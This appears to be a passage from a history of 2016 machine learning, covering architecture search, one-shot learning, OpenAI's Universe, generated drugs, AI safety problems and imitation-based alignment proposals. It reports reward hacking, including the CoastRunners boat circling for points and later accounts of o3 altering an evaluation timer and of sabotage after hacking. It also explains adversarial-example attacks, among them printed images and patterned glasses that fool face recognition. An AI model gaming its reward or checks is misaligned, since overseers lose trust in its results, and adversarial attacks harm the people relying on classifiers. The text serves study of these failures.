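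Later work made the search more manageable. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), the controller made about 50 choices to define two small cells instead of a whole network. According to *Neural Architecture Search*, Pham and colleagues made it faster to evaluate candidate networks in 2018 by having them share weights.

### AI systems in AI research by 2026

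By 2026, laboratories were reporting the automation of much more than the choice of filter sizes. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

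These figures are self-reported and harder to check than an error rate on CIFAR-10, because whether a model "led" a piece of work is a matter of judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reported a less favourable result from an outside test, which gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the main agents ran on a model that Anthropic has since replaced. Still, the rejections suggest that the agents' weakness in 2026 was judging what makes a good result. Zoph and Le's controller never had to make that judgement, because its reward was given as part of the problem.

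### Learning a category from one example

Goodfellow's street-number system needed more than 10 million labelled images. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) tried to reduce that to one per category in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, the June DeepMind paper that Mallah mentioned to Conn.

A matching network receives a few labelled pictures, called the support set, and a new picture to label. It turns each picture into a list of numbers and measures the similarity between the new picture's list and each of the others, on a scale from −1 to 1. It then converts the similarities into weights with the formula that GNMT uses for attention. If five labelled pictures have similarities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 to the new one, their weights are about 0.38, 0.17, 0.17, 0.15 and 0.13, and the network picks the first picture's label. The network can handle a new category without further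 training if a labelled picture of it is added to the support set.

The network does need training beforehand to produce similar lists for pictures of the same thing. Vinyals and colleagues trained it on the same kind of task it would face in the test. For each training step, they drew a few categories at random, took a few examples of each as the support set, and adjusted the weights to reduce errors on other pictures from those categories. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, because practice on many small tasks makes the network better at the next one.

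One test used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. The network trained on 1,200 of the characters. It was then given one drawing of each of five new characters, and had to classify another drawing as one of the five. It was right 98.1% of the time.

| One example per category | Guessing | Best other method listed | Matching network |
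|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5 characters | 20% | 97.3% | 98.1% |
| Omniglot, 20 characters | 5% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet, 5 categories from a random selection | 20% | 87.6% | 93.2% |
| ImageNet, 5 categories of dog | 20% | 59.8% | 58.8% |

The last two rows differ only in which 118 categories the team held back from training. When the team chose these at random, the matching network made a little over half as many errors as a baseline that reused an ordinary classifier's features. When the team held back all the dog categories instead, the network did slightly worse than the baseline. Vinyals and colleagues suspected that random training tasks, which rarely included five similar categories, had not prepared the network for fine distinctions. A classifier trained on every category scored about 99% on such five-way choices.

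The method did poorly on language. The network was given five sentences, each missing a different word, and had to find the one whose missing word would also fill the gap in a new sentence. It was right 32.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 72.8% for a language model that had trained on all the words.

Mallah described one-shot learning to Conn as deducing what a new category looks like from a single example and general background knowledge. The experiments support that description for categories very similar to those in training, but the background knowledge was extensive. The ImageNet version started from a classifier already trained on roughly a million labelled photographs.

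Goodfellow hoped that learning from a few examples would make AI "more democratic", because small organisations would no longer need the huge datasets that only large companies had. Large language models later gained this ability by another route, and can pick up a new task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to Patel as completing patterns, a skill the model acquires from the enormous number of patterns on the internet. Patel put the training data of one such model, Llama 3, at 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers therefore need far more data than anyone used in 2016, even though users now need only a few examples.

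### OpenAI's Universe

OpenAI built Universe in the hope that an agent would become general by practising many different tasks. It let a program use a computer as a person does, by reading the screen's pixels and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle an agent could work with any software. OpenAI's December announcement, *Universe* (2016), introduced about a thousand environments, most of them small browser games. The rest included Atari games and 80 simple web tasks, such as clicking a particular button or answering a message in a simulated email program.

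Only a few hundred environments supplied a reward. For many games, OpenAI used a convolutional network to read the score off the screen. A score can be a poor guide to success, as an agent in a boat-racing game soon showed. The games also ran in real time, so they continued while an agent computed its next action.

OpenAI wanted a single agent that would use its experience in Universe to master unfamiliar environments quickly, which it called "a major step towards general intelligence". It hoped that Universe would do for such agents what ImageNet had done for computer vision. Ilya Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that the main product would be "general-purpose algorithms" that could carry over to robotics and language. In January 2017 Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, told Conn that over the next year the company would like to see agents that could play any racing game after trying a few,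 agents that could do the same with platform games, and even agents that learned to use a web browser.

The first results were much less general. An agent learned fast-moving Pong in an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people playing the same version reached only −11. Reinforcement learning also worked on several racing games, but it failed on some of the web tasks, where the agents had to learn by imitating people. None of these experiments tested whether practice on one game helped with another.

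OpenAI ran a test of that kind in 2018, when it was moving to a successor, Gym Retro, which ran classic console games. In the Retro Contest, entrants could train agents on levels from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* platform games, and the agents then had to play new levels. This was far easier than being able to play any platform game, since the new levels kept the same character and rules. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) reports that the best of 229 teams scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000, starting from a network trained on the earlier levels. The runner-up scored 4,446 with an agent that learned each new level from scratch, so earlier practice seems to have helped little. When the contest opened, *Retro Contest* showed OpenAI's own agents far behind people who had played for an hour.

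OpenAI deprecated Universe in favour of Gym Retro, and in May 2026 it archived Gym Retro too. Karpathy, who had worked on the web tasks, told Patel that the project came "way too early". An agent that starts with random clicks almost never earns a reward to learn from. If a task takes five correct clicks in a row and the screen has 20 things to click on, random clicking succeeds once in 3.2 million attempts. Karpathy thinks the agents needed a network that could already interpret what was on the screen, and he points out that developers now build computer-using agents on top of large language models. OpenAI was right to want an agent that works with ordinary software through a screen and keyboard, but it was wrong about what would make one possible, and Goodfellow's hopes for the following year were much too early.

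### Generated molecules

Chemists took up generative models in 2016 for a narrower purpose, but their work brought GANs outside the software industry. In *The cornucopia of meaningful leads*, Kadurin, Aliper and colleagues (2016), whose team included the company Insilico Medicine, used an adversarial autoencoder to look for cancer drugs. An autoencoder has one network that compresses its input into a short code and another that rebuilds the input from the code. The adversarial version adds a discriminator, which compares the codes with random numbers from a chosen distribution, and the first network trains until the discriminator can't tell the two apart. The second network can then turn new random numbers into new outputs.

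The model learned from molecules with known effects on tumour growth, and it produced fingerprints, which are lists of the chemical features a molecule has. Chemists can use a fingerprint to search for a molecule, but they still have to find or make one that fits. According to *Converging blockchain and next-generation artificial intelligence technologies*, the new fingerprints closely matched highly effective drugs that doctors already used, such as anthracyclines. This match is good evidence that the model had learned something about what makes a molecule a cancer drug, but it isn't evidence that the model could find a better drug.

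Goodfellow had the same reservation, that such models imitate known molecules. He told Conn that the Insilico team had partly got around this by including the concentration at which each molecule worked, so a user could ask for one that worked at a low concentration. He still thought this fell short of real optimisation, and he expected later networks to design "totally new things that outperform what they've seen in the past".

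Insilico's later drug rentosertib is the best test of that forecast so far. It blocks a protein called TNIK to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that AI methods picked out the protein as a target and generated the molecule, and that it took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate for preclinical development. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives three to five years as typical. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* cautions that the 18-month figure comes from the industry itself. The design process was closer to what Goodfellow had wanted, because the aim was to fit the target instead of resembling known drugs. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a system that generated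 molecules to bond with a particular point on TNIK and fill a pocket beside it.

After a safety trial in 78 healthy people, researchers in China gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. According to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, the volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. A gain of about 80 millilitres is enough to matter to a patient. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* gives 98.4 millilitres as the difference from placebo, but on these numbers the difference would be 118.7.

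The trial had four groups of only about 18 people each, and its main purpose was to check safety. The most quoted result comes from the best of three dosing schedules, and choosing the best result tends to exaggerate an effect. Reviews from 2026 still treat the drug's benefit as unconfirmed. Larger trials could settle whether rentosertib works, but determining whether generative design finds better drugs than chemists do would require results from many such drugs, including the ones that failed.

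## Failures shown in 2016, from misspecified rewards to adversarial examples

A program that designs networks or molecules improves only what its reward measures. In 2016, researchers published several cases in which a trained system scored well on its own measure but did something its designers had not wanted. Until then, people who worried about advanced AI had argued mostly from thought experiments.

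### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of a machine-learning system. They thought that talk of superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals tended to become speculative and imprecise, so they chose five problems that people could already run experiments on. They illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

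| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it |
| Reward hacking | The system can earn the reward without doing the job | Gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often | Should bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but can't ask about every object |
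| Safe exploration | Trying things out can itself do damage | Experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective. In the oversight problem, the designer knows the right objective, but checking it often is impractical. Exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even when the objective is right, because the system is still learning or has learned under different conditions.

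Nobody can list everything a robot might break, so Amodei and colleagues considered a general penalty for changing the environment instead of a specific one for breaking vases. The naive version compares the room with its original state, but that would also give the robot a reason to stop people from changing anything. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box. They also considered penalising the robot's influence, using a standard measure of how precisely an agent can control what happens. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or leave it alone.

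"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains why reward hacking turns up in unrelated systems. One cause is that an agent may see only part of its environment, so an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. Another is Goodhart's law, from economics, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. The amount of bleach a robot uses normally reflects how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. An agent may also be able to tamper with the sensor or program that computes its reward. If the reward depends on an abstract judgement, such as whether a room looks clean, a neural network may have to make that judgement, and an agent can exploit the network's mistakes.

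Amodei and colleagues cited a few real cases. In one, engineers used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection, to create a circuit that kept time. The algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer. But the group conceded that such problems might not occur in the relatively simple systems of 2016, or that engineers could correct them along the way without much harm. They expected worse problems as agents became more capable, worked in more complicated surroundings and acted with less supervision.

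The list has lasted fairly well. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still presents the five problems and the robot example, alongside a later, broader definition of safety by Hendrycks and colleagues that includes monitoring and effects on society.

### The boat that never finished its race

OpenAI soon had a much better illustration than the robot in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game included in Universe. Most people who play it try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score points by hitting targets along the route and get none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that anything that scored well would also finish the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark.

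In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared shortly after a boat hit them. It learned to turn in a large circle, timing its movement to hit all three just as they came back. Although it kept catching fire, running into other boats and going the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

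Some made-up numbers illustrate how this could happen. Suppose a normal race takes two minutes and passes 50 targets worth one point each. If a lap of the lagoon takes six seconds and hits three targets, two minutes of circling earns 60 points. Any learning algorithm that finds both strategies and compares their scores will learn to circle the lagoon.

The learning algorithm therefore worked as it should, and the fault lay in the choice of reward. DeepMind (2020) later described the points as a shaping reward, which rewards steps along the way to make the final goal easier to learn. Some shaping rewards leave the best strategy unchanged, but this one made going in circles the best strategy. In OpenAI's account, however, the points came with the game, and nobody had added them as a hint for the agent. They had presumably worked for human players because people already know they are meant to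 finish the race.

Rewarding the boat for finishing the race would easily fix this particular game. In June, Amodei and colleagues had anticipated the objection that bad rewards just reflect careless design, and replied that the general causes would keep producing new cases. The boat is some evidence for their view. Amodei also co-wrote OpenAI's post about it, so the laboratory that made the mistake knew about the problem and had helped publicise it.

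OpenAI suggested three remedies. The agent could imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate its attempts, and very few ratings might have been enough to stop the circling. Or a system could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward for a new one. But a system that had seen many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road doesn't matter much where the stakes are higher. OpenAI also warned that if a neural network inferred the reward, adversarial examples could cause it to assign high reward to situations that match no sensible goal.

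### Why many tiny changes add up

The word "adversarial" means different things in "generative adversarial network" and "adversarial example". In a GAN, two networks compete and both change during training. An adversarial example is an altered input to a trained network whose weights stay fixed, and the adversary is usually a person. Both methods backpropagate to an image's pixels, which GAN training does to adjust the generator's weights and an attacker does to adjust a single picture. Researchers use "adversarial training" both for GANs and for training a classifier on adversarial examples.

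Goodfellow (2018) wrote that he had coined the term "adversarial examples" and that the field had never agreed on a definition. He preferred one that covers any input an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not a person can see the change.

When Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described the effect in neural networks, early guesses at the cause blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks were too linear. Their argument starts with a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε does best by raising every value that has a positive weight and lowering every value that has a negative one. All the small effects then point the same way. With n values and an average weight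 of size m, the score moves by

ε × m × n.

The limit ε on each pixel stays the same however large the picture is, but the total effect grows with n.

Take a colour picture 256 pixels on a side, with 196,608 values between 0 and 1. Suppose the average weight has size 0.01, and the attacker changes each value by 1/255, a single step of brightness in an ordinary image file. The score moves by

(1/255) × 0.01 × 196,608 ≈ 7.7.

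If the classifier converts scores into probabilities as a discriminator does, a starting score of 3 gives the correct label a probability of about 95%. The attack lowers the score to −4.7 and the probability to below 1%, though nobody could see the difference in the picture. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score by about 0.02. The attack also has less effect on smaller pictures, and would move the score of an MNIST digit, which has only 784 pixels, by just 0.03.

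Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that they were close enough to linear for the same trick to work. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which takes only one run of backpropagation, and moved every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raised the loss. On MNIST they had to allow changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which are easy to see but leave the digits readable. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An ensemble of twelve separately trained digit networks did no better, misclassifying 91.1%. On ImageNet, changes too small to see caused a network to classify a panda as a gibbon.

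In August 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* called this explanation "currently generally accepted" and proposed a rival one. Later evidence has weakened the accepted explanation. If a network were linear around each picture, the original and its adversarial version would lie in the same linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found in its experiments that they lay in different regions, and that the network was markedly less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The arithmetic above still proves that linearity is enough to make a model vulnerable, but linearity may not be the main reason the attack works on deep networks.

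### Printed pictures and patterned glasses

Until 2016, attackers of neural networks had changed image files and fed them directly to the classifier. A classifier that gets its images from a camera is a harder target, since printing and photographing a picture might well destroy changes of a few brightness steps. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They altered ImageNet pictures without trying to make the changes survive, then printed both the altered and the ordinary pictures on an office printer. They photographed the pages with a handheld phone in normal indoor light and ran the cropped photographs through an Inception classifier.

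The table gives the share of pictures the classifier labelled correctly when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each row uses 102 randomly chosen pictures.

| Attack | Unaltered picture, photographed | Altered file | Altered picture, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Many small steps | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

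With the crude one-step attack, the classifier got almost two thirds of the photographs wrong, compared with a fifth for unaltered pictures. The most precise attack was almost perfect when the classifier read the image files directly, but it lost most of its effect when the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues thought this was because it relied on subtler changes, which the camera was more likely to destroy. When pixels changed by only 2 brightness steps, even the one-step attack had little effect, and the classifier labelled 54.5% of the altered photographs correctly, against 65.7% of the unaltered ones. With a sample of 102 pictures, each figure has a margin of error of about nine points.

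An attacker can choose which pictures to use instead of taking them at random. When the team used only pictures for which the one-step attack had already succeeded with high confidence on the digital files, the classifier labelled 5.1% of the photographs correctly. The attack required full knowledge of the classifier. The team also fooled a phone app that used a different model, but only in a demonstration with several pictures.

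Face recognition presents a different difficulty, because a person can't repaint every pixel of their face. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled their systems with changes spread over a whole face that averaged 1.7 brightness steps per pixel. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced a much larger average error, about 23 steps per pixel. They therefore made larger changes and confined them to a pair of spectacle frames, which they hoped bystanders would see as colourful glasses and not find suspicious.

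Three of the researchers wore printed eyeglass frames in front of a camera. They tested two face-recognition networks, one trained on 10 people and the other on 143, and tried either to avoid recognition or to pass as another person chosen at random. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the network's confidence exceeded a threshold that a careful operator might set.

| Network and wearer | Avoided recognition | Passed as the other person | With the threshold |
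|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people, wearer A | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people, wearer B | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people, wearer C | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people, wearer A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people, wearer B | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people, wearer C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The wearers avoided recognition easily but were inconsistent at impersonating other people. Wearer C needed larger frames to fool the smaller network, perhaps because he was the only one of the three who wore glasses in its training pictures. The conditions favoured the attackers, who knew the networks' weights and stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows. Sharif and colleagues thought these conditions were realistic for a door with a face scanner, but not for every use of face recognition.

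The researchers also attacked Face++, a commercial system whose workings they could not see. Nextgov's *All it Takes to Steal Your Face Is a Special Pair of Glasses* (2016) reported success in 100% of tests, but for those tests the researchers had edited the glasses into photographs instead of having people wear them.

### From fooled classifiers to the control of AI

Goodfellow told Conn that research on fooling machine-learning systems, and on protecting them, offers "a concrete path to study some of the really hard AI control problems". A month later he and five others made the case at greater length in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017). Their argument has roughly these premises:

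1. The hard problem of AI control is to make systems much more intelligent than people behave as their designers intend.
2. Simple systems already behave in ways that their designers don't intend.
3. Researchers can produce and measure these failures today, and fixing them is difficult enough to need serious research.
4. What researchers learn from fixing them will help with the hard problem.

The experiments support the second premise and much of the third. The argument depends on the fourth, which is mostly implicit. Goodfellow's earlier article, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, justified the research more modestly, as a way to avoid security problems and give algorithms a more accurate understanding of their tasks.

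The history of failed defences gives the fourth premise some support. In 2014, training on adversarial examples cut a digit network's error on one kind of attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. OpenAI reported that the method worked partly by hiding the gradient, which most attackers use to find out which way to change a picture. If a classifier's output barely responds to small changes, attackers lose that information, but the pictures that would fool it still exist. An attacker can find them by training a substitute network on the classifier's answers, attacking the substitute, and using the same pictures on the original.

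Nobody had designed the defence to hide gradients. Training had produced a model that resisted the attacks it was measured against but corrected fewer errors than the measurements indicated. The boat did something similar, which suggests that the two research problems have something in common.

Critics can object that the threat is artificial, because the attacker in these papers usually knows every weight of the network and controls the lighting, and a real attacker would have simpler options. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) judged that the printed pictures seemed to work only in limited settings, with the page right in front of the camera. Some researchers had claimed that adversarial examples posed no danger to self-driving cars, because distance and angle change constantly as a car moves. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*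 (2018) describes how others responded with altered road signs that fooled a sign classifier at high rates in drive-by tests. Krakovna (2017), in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, worried that similar attacks could stop cars from recognising pedestrians.

These replies establish that physical attacks are possible, but not that anyone would bother to carry them out. A better reply for the argument about AI control is that the attacker need not be a criminal. If a network computes the reward, an agent trained to increase it is searching for inputs that the network overrates. Salimans's team gave the same warning about optimising the Inception score, and the programs that beat KataGo also found its blind spots through training.

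A more serious objection is that adversarial examples are errors of perception, while the worry about advanced AI is about its aims. A classifier that mistakes a printed picture of a washer for a safe, as one did, isn't trying to achieve anything. The boat agent had no trouble locating its targets, but it kept circling, and perfect vision would only have made it better at that.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives a partial answer, written before the boat experiment. Amodei and colleagues treated adversarial examples as one form of reward hacking, because an error in a learned reward can give the agent the wrong goal. They also acknowledged that resistance to such examples would solve only part of the problem. That seems right, since work on robust classifiers should help when a network scores the agent's behaviour but would not have helped in CoastRunners, where the game counted the points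 correctly. Progress may also affect the two kinds of failure differently. Better networks will hopefully make fewer errors of perception, but a more capable agent is more likely to find a flaw in its reward.

### Robustness and reward hacking since then

Physical attacks on image classifiers have become more reliable. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the printed-picture test with a newer phone and a method that accounts for how the printer and camera alter the picture. With the same range of changes, from 2 to 16 steps, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero in many settings. The test used only six pictures, so the exact rates mean little, but the result is evidence against the hope that the camera would protect the classifier. Defences for Go programs were also still failing against newly trained adversaries in May 2024.

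Reward hacking has changed more, because the agents themselves have changed. The CoastRunners agent had a few controls and no access to the program that kept the score, whereas agents built on language models write and run code, sometimes on the same machine as the test. According to Longterm Wiki's *Reward Hacking*, a partly machine-written summary, the AI evaluation organisation METR found reward hacking in 1–2% of task attempts by OpenAI's o3 model, and a rate 43 times higher when the model could see the scoring function. In some cases o3 altered the evaluation's timer. The same page describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that had learned to hack rewards in training also misbehaved in other ways, with a 12% rate of sabotage. These second-hand figures are only a rough guide.

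In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote that an agent might have to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. Some agents now plainly have the skills to do so. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026, concluded that OpenAI agents that had attacked another company during a test seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

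### What one case can prove

The boat is still the standard illustration. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), which accompanies a textbook on value alignment, retells the story but describes the web game as an Atari game. The boat example's lasting appeal is understandable, since this one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that an agent with a high score must have done the task.

The boat example is not enough to estimate how often rewards fail. OpenAI wrote about this agent because its behaviour was surprising, and reinforcement learning had worked on several other racing games in Universe. The printed images and the glasses have reported success rates, but those apply to particular networks under conditions the researchers chose. Estimating the risk in ordinary use requires counting failures over many ordinary tasks, including tasks where nothing went wrong. Even a low rate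 could matter for an agent in constant use. If an agent hacks its reward in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 attempts is about 63%.

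## Alignment proposals built on adversarial training

One of OpenAI's remedies for the circling boat was to have the agent imitate people, which needs no hand-written reward. The simplest way to do this is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a network to predict what an expert did in each situation. Its errors compound, because a small mistake takes the agent somewhere the expert never went, where it is more likely to make another. If a cloned driver has a 1% chance of leaving the road at each step and never recovers, its chance of still being on the road is 61% after 50 steps and less than 1% after 500.

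### A discriminator as the source of reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a discriminator to get around this. In their method, GAIL, the discriminator receives a situation s and an action a, and estimates the probability that the pair came from the learner and not the expert. (A GAN's discriminator does the reverse and gives real data the high values.) The two sides compete over

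E_learner[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH.

Training the discriminator raises this quantity, and training the learner's policy lowers it. H measures how random the policy's choices are, and λ sets the weight of that term. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task but one. Against the best possible discriminator, the first two terms are at their minimum only when the learner's situations and actions have the same distribution as the expert's, for the same reason as with images.

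A GAN's generator learns from a gradient that passes back through the discriminator. In GAIL that gradient would also have to pass through the physical world, whose workings are unknown, so GAIL uses reinforcement learning and treats log D as the cost of each action. Suppose that some action in some situation makes up 4% of the expert's behaviour and 1% of the learner's. The best D is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, so the cost is log 0.2, or about −1.6. With the percentages swapped, D is 0.8 and the cost is about −0.2. The learner therefore lowers its cost by choosing actions that the expert takes more often than it does. Because it minimises the total cost over a whole run, it also favours actions that lead back to situations the expert visits.

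Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure move about. The experts were programs that had already learned each task from its true reward, so the same reward could be used to score the imitators. The table shows some of the results (higher is better). Each demonstration has about 50 steps.

| Task | Demonstrations | Random actions | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Expert |
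|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −43.2 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) beat the other methods by a wide margin on every task except Reacher, where it did worse than random actions when given four demonstrations. Two older methods, which could only infer cost functions from a restricted family, did worse than random actions on Ant.

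GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of practice. The humanoid learned from about 4,000 expert steps and 75 million of its own, and learning from the true reward takes roughly as much practice. That much trial and error is acceptable in a simulator but less so for a robot that can hurt someone while it explores. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) still ranks GAIL as the best-known work of its kind.

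### GANs and inferring what an expert wants

If GAIL succeeds completely, its discriminator ends up at ½ everywhere and holds no record of what the expert was trying to do. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover that, by working out a cost function from behaviour. One standard version assumes that an expert produces a whole course of behaviour τ with probability

p(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z,

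where c is the unknown cost and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Experts can make mistakes under this assumption, but costly ones are rare. Behaviour that costs 1 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as behaviour that costs 3.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that a GAN does exactly this after one change. Its generator must be a model whose own probability q(τ) one can compute, and the discriminator must take the form

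D(τ) = p(τ)/(p(τ) + q(τ)),

with the formula above in place of p. Training then adjusts only c and Z. If the generator's loss is the sum of the two usual versions, log(1 − D) − log D, the fractions cancel and leave

c(τ) + log Z + log q(τ).

The generator therefore minimises the learned cost, and the last term encourages varied behaviour. An existing inverse reinforcement learning method already used this loss for its policy, and Finn and colleagues showed that the gradients for c match too. They thought training might be more stable because the best c doesn't depend on the generator, but they ran no experiments to check.

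The result matters for safety because it produces a cost function that people could examine or reuse, whereas GAIL discards its discriminator. But that function is reliable only to the extent that the expert was roughly minimising some cost.

### The argument for imitating a trusted human

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, rejected that assumption for people, whom they called "often irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) laid out eight research topics for systems far more capable than existing ones. The researchers thought it was close to impossible to write a safe general-purpose objective by hand. They also thought it was hard to be confident that a system had learned people's real goals, rather than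 similar goals that would differ in some untested case. They therefore considered training a system to do whatever a trusted human would do given time to think, which requires no theory of what the human wants.

GANs offered a way to train a system to imitate a human. System A answers questions, and system B, the judge, predicts whether each answer came from A or from the human. Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", developed a variant in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. The human always carries out the task, but tries to do it in a way that the judge will mistake for the machine's, while the machine tries to pass for the human. This helps when the machine can't copy the human's usual method, but only if there is another method they can both use. In Christiano's example, it fails because the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl.

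Christiano's case for safety was that nothing in this game optimises for results in the outside world, except the human's own choices. A human would be very unlikely to do something catastrophic, so a judge able to recognise a catastrophe would take it as a sign of the machine, and the machine would learn to avoid it. Put together, the proposals amount to this argument:

1. A trusted human with time to think would act safely.
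2. Training can bring the system to the point where a judge can't tell its acts from the human's.
3. Acts that the judge can't tell apart don't differ in any way that matters.
4. The system will keep acting this way after training.

It would follow that the system's acts are as safe as the human's.

Taylor and colleagues claimed only that the outcome would be no worse than if the trusted human had the system's capabilities, which is weaker than claiming that the human is safe. People with much more power than they are used to may well do harm, and a perfect imitation would copy their mistakes. This premise still seems the least worrying.

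It is less clear that training can get that far. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that a system might need a detailed psychological model of an engineer to imitate one designing a new jet engine, and that this model could be much harder to learn than engineering. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk on the same agenda, lists the difficulty of imitating human behaviour as one of six potential problems with highly capable systems. GAN training can also cycle around its solution without converging.

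Nearly reaching it may not be enough, either. If d is the largest gap between the probabilities that the human and the system give to any kind of act, the best possible judge of single acts, shown equal numbers from each, is right with probability ½(1 + d). Even if that judge is right only 50.5% of the time, d is 1%, so the system could do something the human never would in one act out of a hundred. To keep that rate below one in a million this way, the best judge's accuracy must stay below 50.00005%, and measuring accuracy that precisely would take about a trillion comparisons. A judge that can recognize a catastrophe when it sees one could need only a few million acts, but it would have to see the catastrophe happen, or a simulation of it. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees as strong as zero significant mistakes after some point.

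### Looking right and being right

The weakest premise is that whatever the judge misses doesn't matter. Taylor and colleagues gave the simplest counterexample themselves. If B understands grammar but not content, A learns to write grammatical answers rather than correct ones. A smarter judge would fix that case, but even a judge much more intelligent than the program could miss other flaws. For example, a program asked to write a novel might copy an existing one and reword it. The program needs only one book to do this, but the judge may have to search through every existing novel to detect it.

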